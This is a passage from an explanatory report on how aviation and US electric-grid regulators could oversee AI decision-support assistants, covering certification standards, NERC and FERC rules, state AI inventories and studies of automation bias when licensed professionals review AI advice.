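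DO-330's central question also applies in the control room, although the document covers engineers' tools and not software that people consult during operations. Before the company in the invented case bought its assistant, an operator who wanted to close a breaker would presumably have looked at the outage schedule and run a power-flow study, which calculates how the lines would be loaded afterwards. If operators still do both every time, they should catch an error by the assistant before anyone acts on it. If they stop looking at the schedule because the assistant is supposed to have read it, the assistant has replaced a check, much like a tool under the second criterion. If the assistant prepares a command that an operator sends to the grid with one keystroke, it resembles a code generator.

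An operator who clicks "approve" does not repeat either check. The company could truthfully tell a regulator that an operator approves every recommendation, even though the assistant had replaced both the schedule and the study on that hot afternoon. An assessor would have to watch what operators do in the minutes after a line trips, because the procedure may have been written for calmer conditions.

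### The tablet in the cockpit

Pilots already use advisory software that no authority has certified as aircraft equipment. An *electronic flight bag*, now often an ordinary tablet, replaces the manuals, charts and calculation tables that crews once carried on paper. It is the closest existing parallel to an AI assistant for a licensed operator, because it provides information that the pilot then acts on.

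The rules sort the applications by what happens if they fail or a pilot misuses them. Type A applications, such as a viewer for company documents, have no safety effect. Type B applications, such as navigation charts and calculations of weight and balance or take-off speeds, can have a minor effect at most. Neither type may replace equipment that the aircraft must carry, and anything with a potential effect worse than minor cannot be an electronic flight bag application. European guidance also excludes software that crews would use to manage essential aircraft systems after a failure.

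The authority then approves the airline's use of the software. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does this through an entry in the airline's operations specifications, the document that lists what the airline may do. In Europe, commercial airlines need approval for Type B applications but not for Type A. To get approval, an airline must assess the risks and the display, check the accuracy of any performance calculations, write procedures, train its crews and name someone to manage the system. It also needs a plan for when the tablet fails. The pilot in command remains responsible for the flight.

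This is much cheaper than certifying equipment, and it covers things that a product approval leaves out, such as training and the loading of current data. It works only if the "minor" classification is correct. In March 2009 an Emirates crew in Melbourne calculated their take-off settings on a laptop. The laptop worked correctly, but a pilot had entered a weight of 262.9 tonnes instead of 362.9 tonnes, and later cross-checks missed the error. The aircraft struck its tail on the runway, ran off the end and only just got airborne. Nobody was hurt.

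The effects of such an error are minor only if the crew catches it. Airlines teach their crews to make independent calculations and compare them. This usually works, but the classification relies on the check before anyone knows whether it will work on a given flight. Regulators have since looked at other defences. EASA's work programme, the *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026), includes a rulemaking task on errors in take-off performance and position for large aeroplanes.

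A grid scheme modelled on this approach could authorise a transmission company to use a named assistant for stated tasks. It might allow the assistant to find procedures and help plan next week's maintenance, provided that staff were trained and had a fallback. The exclusion for managing systems after a failure would rule out the invented case, in which the operator asked for help because a line had just tripped. A regulator would need something closer to equipment certification to permit that use.

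### Where the chain from requirement to code breaks

Under DO-178C, developers turn each system requirement into software requirements, then into more detailed ones, and then into code. Reviewers trace these links in both directions to find requirements that have not been implemented, as well as code that has no requirement behind it and might do something nobody asked for.

A joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE International, an engineering standards body, has worked on AI since 2019. Its presentation to an FAA meeting, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), explains why the tracing fails for machine learning. Engineers develop a learned model from data, not from a full set of written requirements. People cannot directly understand the model's internal design or trace it back to what the system is supposed to do.

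A neural network that looks for runways in camera images runs on code that is mostly multiplication and addition, which engineers can trace and test in the usual way. But the network's behaviour comes from millions of learned numbers, none of which corresponds to a requirement such as "recognise a wet runway at dusk". Coverage tests are also much less useful, because a single image may run nearly every statement in the program. The developer could therefore meet the Level C coverage objective without learning whether the network can recognise runways.

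People recognise a runway easily, but they cannot write a full requirement with rules that cover every runway in every light. Part of the specification is therefore in the training examples, so checking the system has to include checking them.

### Learning assurance

EASA fills this gap with what it calls *learning assurance*. The idea is to apply to data and training the discipline that DO-178C applies to requirements and code. The developer has to:

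- define the operating domain, which for the runway detector would include the light, the weather, the distance and the types of runway;
- collect data that represent that domain, trace where they came from, and keep separate sets for training, tuning and final testing;
- document the training, then test how well the model performs on data it has not seen and whether small disturbances change its answers;
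- install the model on the hardware that will run it and test it again, because the conversion can change its behaviour;
- monitor its performance in service.

A poorly defined operating domain could have led to the line B error. If the assistant's domain had included days with planned outages, the developer would have needed test cases with lines out of service, and some with late or missing outage data. If the domain had required a live link to the company's schedule, an assistant without that link would have been operating outside its domain.

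EASA combines this with its levels of AI, which describe how authority is divided between the human and the machine. Level 0, below the three levels already introduced, covers AI that processes information with no direct user and no link to a decision. Levels 1 to 3 each have two parts, as a flight school's head of training explains in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article for the aviation training industry. Level 1A assists people in general, and 1B helps them make decisions. At Level 2A the human and the system cooperate, and at 2B they collaborate. At Level 3A a human can override the AI, and at 3B nobody can.

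An assistant that recommends a switching sequence would be at Level 1B, but it would not necessarily be low-risk. Software that only advised a crew which engine to shut down would have no authority over the aircraft, yet wrong advice could cause a crash. EASA told Halldale that safety impact is an additional criterion for setting the assurance requirements, so a developer needs to know both the system's level and the severity of its failures. A scheme that classified grid tools only by whether they act or advise would leave out that severity.

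### EASA's first proposal

On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, with its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. The specifications respond to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which apply to aviation through the sector's own rules. They are general and cover AI assurance, human factors and ethics for Level 1 and Level 2 AI. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, which reprints the agency's announcement, the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised machine learning and leaves generative AI for later.

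EASA would at first cap how critical a function an AI system, including an assistant, may perform. It would also bar safety-related systems from continuing to learn in service, so developers would have to retrain a model offline and introduce the new version through a controlled, documented change. Organisations would have to define measurable performance indicators and keep records that an investigator could follow.

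The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that humans must remain the only decision-makers, and warned against rules that could be read as giving AI even limited operational authority. This position conflicts with Level 2, which includes systems that take decisions automatically under human oversight. The association also considers systems whose workings nobody can follow unsuitable for safety-critical uses, which would exclude many neural networks, depending on how much explanation counts as enough. Industry was involved in the text from the start. According to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*, the group that helped develop it included Amazon, Boeing, Thales and the training company CAE, along with the FAA.

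The consultation was due to end in February 2026 and closed in March. EASA had not published its responses by 10 September, according to Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal is meant to add the general requirements to the rules for each part of aviation. EASA had planned to consult on it in the first quarter of 2026, but Ryan still described it as forthcoming in September. EASA plans to make final decisions on the general framework in 2027, and its plan extends to 2028 for areas such as aerodromes.

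The second proposal matters more to licensed operators than the first. EASA's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, list 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks to amend, including those for aircrew, air traffic controllers' licences and air operations. The air operations regulation contains Europe's electronic flight bag rules, so a future AI application on a pilot's tablet may have to meet both those rules and the new AI requirements. A separate task on advanced flight-deck technology, or "smart cockpits", is on hold.

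In June 2026 EASA proposed a third issue of its concept paper on AI, which adds Level 3, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and symbolic AI. It took comments until 12 August. The flight school's head of training reads the agency's roadmap to mean that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035. If that is right, almost all the AI that airlines use in the next few years will be advisory.

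### An industry standard still in draft

EASA's specifications set out what a developer must achieve, but engineers also need an agreed way to achieve it, as DO-178C provides for conventional software. The EUROCAE and SAE committee is writing one, to be published as both ED-324 and ARP6983. The committee's first ballot within SAE ended in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. In August 2025 the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, still lists the document as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026.

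The first edition will cover only models that learn from labelled examples and stay fixed afterwards, and only up to Level C. A developer therefore cannot use the standard for a function if the hazard assessment shows that its failure would be hazardous or catastrophic. The edition will not cover human factors or information security, and EUROCAE plans separate reports on them.

The draft also departs from DO-178C by treating safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". Under DO-178C, an assessor mainly checks whether the developer did the required work, and treats any known error in the code as something to fix or justify. A learned model will make some errors on any realistic test, so the developer has to set an acceptable error rate beforehand and then measure the model against it. This brings back the failure rate that software levels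 avoid, and a very low rate is hard to demonstrate by testing. The Level C cap keeps the required rates within a range that testing can more plausibly demonstrate.

Designers can sometimes bring a function under such a cap by changing the system around the model. The UK's military aviation regulator, MAA (2025), recommends limiting early uses of machine learning to fixed models in a defined operating domain, and notes that design choices can make the AI component less critical. A control room could do this by copying UpDoc's design, in which a conventional program vets the model's plans. The evidence would then have to focus on that program and its outage data.

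### The FAA treats AI as a tool

The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* creates no new rules. It starts from existing law, under which any aircraft system must perform its intended function without creating an unacceptable hazard. The agency acknowledges that industry has no accepted method for showing that AI meets this standard. For now, developers have to propose their own methods and agree on them with the FAA, which leaves room for new ideas but makes it hard to predict what the agency will accept.

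The roadmap separates *learned* AI, which stays fixed after training, from *learning* AI, which keeps adapting in operation, and calls for a different method of assurance for each. It favours starting with low-risk uses and building on the experience. Aviation already has some of that experience. The FAA points out that ACAS X, the newest family of collision-avoidance systems, uses risk models that came from machine learning, while the older system followed scenarios that engineers had worked out.

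The FAA also insists that AI is an algorithm, not a colleague, and that it "cannot be a copilot but can perform autopilot functions". It argues that describing machines as human-like blurs who is responsible and misleads pilots about how the system will fail. Designers and maintainers are accountable unless the law assigns responsibility elsewhere.

The US medical regulator's August 2026 paper suggests nearly the opposite, that AI might take examinations and work under supervision, as doctors do. The FAA's argument seems better for an AI assistant. Examinations work for people partly because someone who answers 75 questions well can usually handle related ones, and because examiners know roughly how people fail. A model might pass the same examination and then omit an outage that no trainee would overlook. However, the medical proposal includes a period of supervised use, an advantage that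 the FAA's preference for small steps only partly matches.

The FAA, which runs US air traffic control as well as regulating aviation, is also starting to use AI itself. In October 2026, Democrats on the House transportation committee asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, to review how the FAA had assessed the risks of its new AI-driven air traffic tool (Johnsson, 2026, *Democratic lawmakers take aim at FAA’s new AI-driven air traffic tool*). The following month, the FAA's administrator said the agency was looking at AI for its own certification projects (Daleo, 2026, *Bedford*).

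### Language models arrive by the side door

Language models fit poorly into this framework. EASA's proposal leaves generative AI for later, and the first edition of ED-324 excludes language models because developers train them largely on unlabelled text and often refine them by reinforcement learning. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of EASA slides presented by Waller, puts them under "hybrid AI", together with systems that combine learning with logical reasoning.

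Companies are going ahead anyway, mostly with advisory uses. Airbus signed an agreement with the French developer Mistral AI in May 2026, and Aviation Week's *Airbus' Link With Mistral AI Targets Documentation, Pilot Assistance* (2026) reports on the first uses Airbus has in mind. According to EASA (2025), Lufthansa Group has worked with the agency on a language-model assistant for troubleshooting. FOR-DEC AI, a cockpit system from the Spanish firm Kairós that helps crews compare options and spot uncertainty, was one of ten finalists in a competition at EASA's AI conference in September 2026. Ryan reports that the company told prospective users that "the pilot remains the decision-maker".

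Until the new rules arrive, such products will probably enter through the routes for electronic flight bags and for tools used inside approved organisations. An application that searches the manuals and quotes the right page fits the electronic flight bag route fairly well. But the European guidance excludes using the same application to tell a pilot what to do about a failing engine. EASA suggests that authorities ask every applicant what the system should not be used for. A company installing an assistant in a control room could ask its vendor the same question before asking about accuracy.

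## Rules on the operator instead of the tool: electric grid reliability

US grid regulators set rules for the companies that run the bulk power system (the high-voltage grid and the large generators connected to it), check whether they comply, and fine them if they don't. The regulators don't approve operating software, so a company can use whatever software it likes as long as it keeps the grid within its limits, staffs its control room with certified operators and protects its computers. Congress made these rules mandatory after the blackout of 14 August 2003, in which software failures left operators unaware of what was happening on their network.

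### The software failures of August 2003

Shortly after 14:14 that day, the alarm program stalled in the control room of FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio. The operators' screens did not show that it had stopped, so they took the lack of alarms to mean that the network was healthy. Between 15:05 and 15:41, three of the company's high-voltage lines sagged into trees and tripped, and no alarm sounded. When an operator at a neighbouring company called about a line that had briefly opened, FirstEnergy's staff had seen no sign of it and discounted the call. The server that ran the alarm program had failed at 14:41. Its backup took over, including the stalled program, and failed 13 minutes later. Technicians restarted the system but did not ask the operators whether the alarms were working again.

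MISO, the regional grid operator, was FirstEnergy's *reliability coordinator*, which oversees several companies' networks and can order them to act. MISO relied on a *state estimator*, a program that combines thousands of measurements into one consistent picture of the flows on the network, and on another program that uses this picture to predict what would happen if any single line failed. Soon after noon the state estimator stopped giving usable results because its model of the network still showed an Indiana line as available when it was out of service. An analyst corrected the model but forgot to switch automatic running back on. By the time MISO noticed, the model was missing another outage, on a line in Ohio, and the program failed again. It was fully working by 16:04, about two minutes before the start of the uncontrolled spread of failures that left some 50 million people without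 power.

MISO had the same problem as the invented case, where the software treated a line as available when it was out for maintenance. But a state estimator compares its model with live measurements, so MISO's analysts could see that the result was bad when the two disagreed. A language-model assistant that lacks the same fact may well write a confident recommendation anyway.

The task force that investigated the blackout wanted better training and an evaluation by NERC of the real-time tools that operators used. Its leading recommendation, though, was to make reliability standards mandatory for the companies, with penalties for violations.

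### Section 215 and the companies it covers

Until then NERC had depended on voluntary compliance. It could find that a company had broken a rule but could not fine it. In 2005 Congress added section 215 to the Federal Power Act. Under that section, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission, chooses a single organisation to write and enforce reliability standards. FERC chose NERC, and the first standards became mandatory in 2007.

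FERC can approve a standard, send it back, or order NERC to write one on a given subject, but it cannot write the text. Industry teams draft each standard, and the industry votes on it. In March 2026, FERC approved one such standard, CIP-003-11, finding that it improves reliability by strengthening the cyber security of lower-risk systems (Federal Register, 2026). The process is slow. FERC approved a standard on planning for extreme temperatures in February 2025, about 20 months after ordering it (MRO, 2026), and a vendor could replace the model underneath an assistant several times in that period.

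The law gives FERC authority over the users, owners and operators of the bulk power system. NERC keeps a register of them, which is why they are called "registered entities". A firm that only writes software for control rooms is not a user, owner or operator, and neither is the developer of the general-purpose model the firm builds on, so NERC cannot set standards for them, inspect them or fine them. FERC accepted this limit in 2016, when it ordered NERC to write a standard on supply-chain security but told it not to place obligations directly on suppliers.

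Six regional bodies do most of the checking on NERC's behalf. They audit the companies that run transmission control centres at least every three years, and companies also report their own violations. The maximum penalty is now more than $1.5 million per violation per day. In 2019 NERC fined one group of companies $10 million for 127 violations of the cyber security standards. FERC has also run its own cyber security audits every year since fiscal 2016, according to its *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2025).

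Each year NERC tells its auditors which risks to concentrate on. Its 2027 plan has five of these "risk elements", down from seven in 2026, according to *NERC 2027 CMEP Implementation Plan*, a commentary by the grid security consultancy Ampyx Cyber. The security element now includes the control of many facilities from one place, which matters when several companies share a tool.

### Standards for people and operations

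The name of each NERC standard begins with letters that identify its subject: PER for personnel, TOP for transmission operations, IRO for reliability coordinators, and CIP (critical infrastructure protection) for security.

The PER standards govern training as well as certification. A company must list the real-time tasks that matter for reliability in its control room, train its operators on them, and verify that each operator can do each task. If a task changes, the company has six months to verify its operators again. If an assistant changes how operators respond to a line trip, that could reasonably count as a change to the task, so the training rules apply to it indirectly. But the company decides whether the task has changed. In the invented case, even if the company had treated the month-old model as a change to the task, it would have had five months left to verify that its operators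 could work with it.

Under TOP-001, a transmission operator must act to keep flows within limits and must make sure someone assesses the state of the network at least once every 30 minutes. IRO-008 sets the same interval for reliability coordinators. This *real-time assessment* covers present conditions and what would happen if a piece of equipment failed. NERC's definition lists the inputs it must reflect, including transmission outages. A company may carry out the assessment itself or buy it from someone else.

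A proper assessment would therefore have shown line B as out of service. But the standard does not require anyone to assess each switching sequence that an assistant proposes, and much can happen in the half hour between assessments. Afterward, auditors could ask the transmission company why line C had exceeded its limit and whether the company had followed its plan for such an overload, but they would have no rule for judging the assistant's recommendation.

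Two later standards, TOP-010 for transmission operators and IRO-018 for reliability coordinators, apply the lessons of 2003 most directly. A company must have a separate process that warns operators if the alarm software stops working. With such a process, FirstEnergy's operators would have known within minutes that their alarms had failed. The company must also set criteria for judging the quality of its real-time data and of the analysis behind its assessments, show operators that quality, and have a procedure for dealing with problems.

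These requirements come closer than anything else in the grid standards to testing a decision tool. But the company still chooses its own criteria, and the requirements cover the analysis used in the assessment, not an assistant that reads the finished assessment and recommends an action. NERC could close that gap by extending the requirements to software that recommends actions. This would be a much smaller change than approving products, since the company would still judge the software, but the company would have to decide in advance what counts as acceptable advice and warn the operator when the assistant is working without current outage data.

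### Standards for cyber security

The CIP standards say more about software than the operating standards do. They ask whether an attacker could get at it.

| Standard | What the company must do | What it could bring to light about an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| CIP-002 | Rate its computer systems as high, medium or low impact according to their possible effect on the grid | Whether the other security rules apply to it, and how strictly |
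| CIP-004 | Train and vet staff, and control access to systems and sensitive information | Who can reach control systems or protected data through it |
| CIP-007 | Close unneeded network ports, install security patches, guard against malware and log security events | Known security flaws in the computers that run it |
| CIP-013 | Have a plan for managing security risks from suppliers | Whether the vendor will disclose incidents and weaknesses |

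Most of this depends on how a company rates its systems under CIP-002. FERC staff wrote in their 2025 audit report that "identification and categorization are the foundation of the Reliability Standards" (quoted in Beard, 2025, *FERC emphasizes cyber impact rating compliance*). A company that rates a system too low may leave out controls the system needs.

An AI assistant is hard to rate under the main test, which is whether the loss, degradation or misuse of a system would harm the operation of the grid within 15 minutes of when it is needed. Any assistant that operators consult during emergencies seems to meet this test. NERC's explanatory material for CIP-002 counts awareness of the state of the grid among the functions that a company should consider, and an operator who has minutes to relieve an overloaded line can follow bad advice well within that time. A company could argue that its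 assistant doesn't meet the test because it cannot open a breaker, so nothing happens to the grid until a person acts. That reading is cheaper for the company, which makes the initial decision.

Of the standards, CIP-013 comes closest to regulating vendors. Before buying certain systems, a company has to plan how it will assess the supplier's security, including whether the supplier will report incidents, disclose weaknesses and let the buyer verify where the software came from. The standard expressly excludes the actual terms of the contract and whether the vendor keeps to them, so a company can comply by asking for the right promises. CIP-010 covers changes to a system's configuration, but Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* explains that a vendor can update a model without altering anything in the recorded baseline.

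The lessons from FERC's 2025 audits included checking the compliance work that third parties do for registered entities, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Staff Audit Report Identifies CIP Standard Compliance Risks in FY2025* (2025). Some companies had bought services advertised as "CIP-compliant" that did not meet particular requirements, according to *FERC's 2025 Lessons Learned* by Industrial Defender, a security vendor with an obvious interest in the subject. NERC doesn't certify products as compliant, so a label like that is only advertising. A vendor could also call an AI assistant "NERC-ready", and buyers would have no register to check.

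The federal government can regulate equipment through other laws. An executive order of 26 August 2026 declared a national emergency over foreign-made equipment for the bulk power system, including software and vendors' remote access, according to Ampyx Cyber's *Bulk-Power System Executive Order 2026*. That power concerns where a product comes from and who might tamper with it, so it would not cover an American AI assistant that recommends using a line under maintenance.

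### What FERC's auditors found in 2026

On 13 October 2026 FERC staff published the lessons from that year's cyber security audits. One of the three lessons is about AI, which the report calls "super intelligence", following the current administration's usage. Auditors found AI tools increasingly embedded in networks that the CIP standards cover, according to Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*. Companies generally had the tools under control, but they differed in how they handled the tools' access to grid systems and to sensitive information about those systems. The report's examples are ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot (Ampyx Cyber, *AI Change Control and NERC CIP*), which are general office products that weren't designed for control rooms.

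The auditors visited only a small number of companies and the audits are not public, so the finding is good evidence that AI is used in these networks but doesn't reliably show how common it is. The report creates no new standard, and some of its advice is voluntary, including practices that go beyond what the standards require.

FERC staff placed the AI finding under requirements R4, R5 and R6 of CIP-004-7. R4 requires the company to authorise access according to need and review it regularly. R5 requires it to remove a person's access promptly when that person leaves or changes jobs. R6 applies similar controls to sensitive information about grid systems, wherever the company stores it. The standard also requires security training and background checks before people receive access to the more important systems. A chatbot can't undergo a background check, and the standard doesn't require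 an equivalent check of a model's origin or behaviour.

In the invented case, an auditor applying these requirements could establish that the assistant had permission to read the alarms and that nobody could use it to reach a breaker, but would have no reason to check whether it had data showing that line B was out. Access rules could even have contributed to the error. A cautious security team might well refuse to connect a new AI tool to the outage schedule. That would satisfy the auditor, but the assistant would then be recommending actions based on incomplete information about the network. An accreditation scheme would have to consider security and accuracy together, because the data an assistant needs to give sound advice are often the data the company is trying to protect.

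### Advice that binds nobody

NERC has addressed the quality of AI advice in a white paper, not in its standards. The paper, published in November 2024, covers AI in real-time operations and includes an industry survey. The paper's position is that the operator must have the final say. It leaves legal questions open and, as a white paper, imposes no duties.

The white paper's position fits the rest of the system, in which the certified operator has the authority to act and the company answers for the result. But it doesn't show companies how to make the operator's final say an effective check on the tool. In its 2025 paper, ERCOT expected AI decision support to give operators recommendations "during critical moments", when they have the least time to check them. The position also leaves responsibility largely unsettled. The company may have to explain why it bought the tool if an operator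 rejects a correct recommendation and a line trips, or why it trusted the tool if an operator follows a wrong one.

More detailed advice came in December 2025 from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), together with Australia's cyber security centre and agencies from several other countries. Their joint guidance covers AI in *operational technology*, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. It advises companies to:

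- understand the particular risks of AI and train their staff accordingly;
- consider whether a task needs AI at all, and get vendors to disclose any AI in their products;
- set up governance and test systems before relying on them;
- keep people in charge, with a safe way to carry on if the AI fails.

The agencies also warn that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in these environments. The hypothetical assistant met the letter of that warning because the operator approved the switching sequence, however little they checked it. The agencies' advice on vendors is more useful to a regulator. A company's contract with a vendor can include disclosure, testing and a right to switch off AI features, and NERC could in principle require companies to ask for such terms even though it cannot bind the vendor.

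NERC's work in 2026 has mostly concerned security. In January it published its *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (2026), which examines whether the existing CIP standards give enough baseline protection against new risks. It would be more relevant to an AI assistant's mistakes to review whether the operating standards still work when a learned model sits between the measurements and the operator.

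### State regulators begin with an inventory

States regulate the utilities that serve local customers, and section 215 lets states act on reliability as long as they don't contradict the federal standards. It also specifically allows New York to set stricter reliability rules within the state, provided that they don't make the grid less reliable elsewhere.

On 17 September 2026 New York's Public Service Commission opened a proceeding, Case 26-M-0552, on how utilities use AI. Walton (2026), in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*, reports that the regulators saw new risks for critical infrastructure. Utilities' uses of AI so far include inspecting facilities, modelling outages and serving customers (King, 2026, *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*).

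The order names 12 electric, gas and water utilities, including Con Edison, National Grid and Central Hudson. According to Ampyx Cyber's *New York Utility AI Inventory Order*, they had to make two filings by 16 November 2026, unless they obtained an extension. One had to list every use of AI and describe the system, its purpose and "the level of human oversight". The other had to disclose the policies that govern those uses, including testing before deployment and the means of overriding the software. The Commission will review the policies against each utility's legal duty to provide safe and reliable service.

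Dennis Dibari, who presented the order for the Commission's staff, called it "step zero". He said he would propose that utilities update the inventory as new uses appear. The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) says utilities must report twice a year, and the Commission's chair said the same at the meeting, but the order's text contains only the two filings.

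Arizona is at an earlier stage. Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson opened an inquiry in March 2026 into how electricity, gas and water utilities use AI in areas such as forecasting, storm response and plant operations. One utility, Arizona Public Service, responded in April. The state's regulator scheduled a workshop for 21 October with four utilities, its own staff and the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body.

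If the company in the invented case had to make New York's filings, its inventory entry might describe an assistant that recommends switching and redispatch, with an operator approving every action. That entry would be accurate whether or not the assistant had access to the outage schedule. The filing on testing would reveal more, particularly if it stated whether anyone had tried the assistant with a line out of service. An inventory also goes out of date quickly, since a vendor can change the assistant the month after the company describes it.

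Still, an inventory shows a regulator which companies use which tools, and NERC has no such list. If the 12 filings name vendors and underlying models, New York will be able to see whether several of its utilities depend on the same vendor or model.

### Why hold the company to results

NERC prefers what it calls *results-based* standards. Some set an outcome, such as keeping flows within limits, while others require a particular competence or a precaution against a known risk. This approach has held up well as technology has changed. A transmission operator that exceeds a limit has the same duty to act whether the plan came from a paper manual, a power-flow program or a language model, so nobody had to rewrite TOP-001 when language models appeared. If regulators accredited the tools instead, each new version of an assistant might have to wait for review.

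The company can also judge better than a distant regulator whether an assistant suits its network. A day of trials in its own control room could show that the assistant was not connected to the outage schedule, which a national test of the product would probably miss.

Accountability is also clearer. A company that buys a real-time assessment from a contractor remains responsible to NERC for having one, and it can't escape a penalty by blaming the contractor's software. The risk of fines gives the buyer a reason to press its vendor for tests and warranties, though how much this achieves depends on the buyer's bargaining power. A specialist vendor with a few dozen utilities as customers will probably listen to each of them, but the developer of a general-purpose model with millions of users has little reason to disclose its training data to one transmission company.

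A duty to achieve results works best when bad results are frequent enough to learn from. Large blackouts are rare, and a company can go years without one while its operators gradually stop checking an AI assistant's advice. Regulators set standards on training and data quality partly because they can't wait for a blackout to find out who was unprepared, but no equivalent standard yet covers advice from software.

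### One defect in many control rooms

The audits cover one company at a time, but a popular assistant may run in dozens of control rooms. FERC's 2026 report describes a version of this problem without AI. In two arrangements, a parent company or contractor controlled power stations for several registered operators from a single control centre. Each operator rated its own systems as low impact, and none of their rating procedures took account of the combined generation, which met the criteria for medium impact. The threshold for such a centre is 1,500 megawatts, so five operators with 400 megawatts each could all rate their systems as low impact while one centre controlled 2,000 megawatts.

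A shared assistant would go unnoticed in the same way. Each transmission company could correctly report that it had one advisory tool and an operator who approved every action. It would not have to report that a hundred other companies relied on the same model, and auditors would not have to count how many did.

Rare faults are also much harder to find from inside one company. Suppose, for illustration, that an assistant overlooks an outage in one of every thousand emergencies, and that a control room has ten emergencies a year. One company would wait a century, on average, for its first case. A hundred companies together would see about one a year, but each would happen at a different company, which might well blame the operator. Only someone who collected records from all of them would notice the pattern, much as only researchers with thousands of hospital records could see how many sepsis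 cases Epic's model had missed.

The grid's overlapping supervision would help less than it appears to. A reliability coordinator is supposed to catch what a transmission operator misses, but in 2003 both FirstEnergy and MISO lost essential software on the same afternoon, for unrelated reasons. If a coordinator and the companies it oversees all used assistants built on the same model, one cause could mislead all of them at once, and their agreement would look like confirmation that they were right.

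NERC circulates warnings after things go wrong. NERC's *Lessons Learned Posted* (2026) announced two in June 2026, one about the failover of a control system from its main computers to its backup and the other about a loss of telecommunications caused by poor oversight of a contractor. NERC can also send formal alerts and require companies to say what they have done in response. But these channels depend on someone recognising the fault. Companies must report large losses of supply and any complete loss of their monitoring that lasts 30 minutes or more. A wrong recommendation that an operator catches in time falls into neither category, although reporting it could warn every other user before the fault causes harm.

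The alarm program that stalled in Ohio was a commercial product that other utilities also used. Its maker, GE, eventually traced the failure to two processes that could try to change the same data at once. GE said its customers had run the software for more than three million hours without setting off the fault. The company then sent them a fix. NERC had no power to order GE to provide one, and it would have no such power today over the vendor of an AI assistant.

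## Whether a licensed person's review counts as a safeguard

Regulators set lower requirements for advisory software mainly because a licensed person decides whether to act on it. US medical device law exempts some software if the clinician can check the reasons for its advice, and NERC's white paper leaves the final decision to the grid operator. The argument is that the licensed person is competent to judge the advice, has the time and information to check it, and will reject it if it is wrong. Few errors should then reach the patient or the grid, so the tool needs less proof than software that acts alone.

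These are factual claims about people at work, and researchers have tested some of them, mostly in medicine. All the claims have to be true, because even an excellent operator will catch few errors without time to look for them.

### Competent people and wrong advice

A licence shows that someone can do a job, but examiners rarely test whether they can judge a machine's advice about it. A certified dispatcher, for example, knows how to relieve an overloaded line but may know little about how language models fail.

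*Automation bias*, the tendency to over-rely on a machine, can lead people to follow a wrong recommendation or to overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm. Experiments in simulated cockpits in the 1990s produced both kinds of error.

One might expect training to help. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on language models, which covered how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

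The doctors who received unaltered advice scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The doctors with unaltered advice ranked the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the others.

The second group's figures combine cases with good advice and cases with bad advice. If those doctors did as well as the first group on the three cases with unaltered advice, they put the right diagnosis first in only about 62% of the cases with flawed advice. Even that may overstate how well they reviewed the advice, because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, and some of the rest may have avoided the errors by never reading them. The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't separate the harm of bad advice from the loss of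 good advice.

Better displays can help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a later trial with 72 AI-trained physicians and ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors in three of six recommendations. One group saw only the recommendations. The second group also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light accuracy rating for each case, which the researchers derived from three language models of different families. The second group scored significantly higher. But such ratings work only when the other models don't share the first one's mistake.

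In both trials, half of the altered sets of advice were wrong. A control-room assistant that is wrong 1% of the time would give operators little practice at spotting errors and good reason to trust it, so they might catch a smaller share of its errors. But the patients in the first trial were fictitious, and people may check more carefully when a city's electricity depends on it.

### Time and information to check

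The doctors in Pakistan had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, while the operator in the invented case had only a few minutes to understand the alarms, check the recommendation and carry it out.

A high volume of routine work can also leave a reviewer little time for each decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that approving each decision becomes rubber-stamping as the volume grows. Khuhro puts the number of new transmission outage requests in the California ISO's area at about 200 a day. If an assistant assessed all of them and one person reviewed its work in an eight-hour shift without a break, that person would have 2.4 minutes for each request.

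Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, match the form of oversight to the task. They would have automatic systems with built-in safeguards handle balancing that must happen within milliseconds, because people are physically too slow. They would require human approval for high-consequence actions, such as restoring service. Redispatch after a line trips falls between these, since the operator has time to approve the plan but perhaps not to check it. Sharma and Pursiainen also point out that stress narrows people's attention and that a stream of AI alerts can overload them.

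Even so, advice can help people under time pressure. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) tested 35 medical providers on 12 emergency scenarios, with information arriving as each scenario unfolded. The researchers set a simulated AI to be right 75% of the time and told participants only that it could make mistakes. Providers made correct decisions more often with the AI's information and recommendations than without AI support. That is a good reason to give people such a tool, but it doesn't show that they caught most of its errors.

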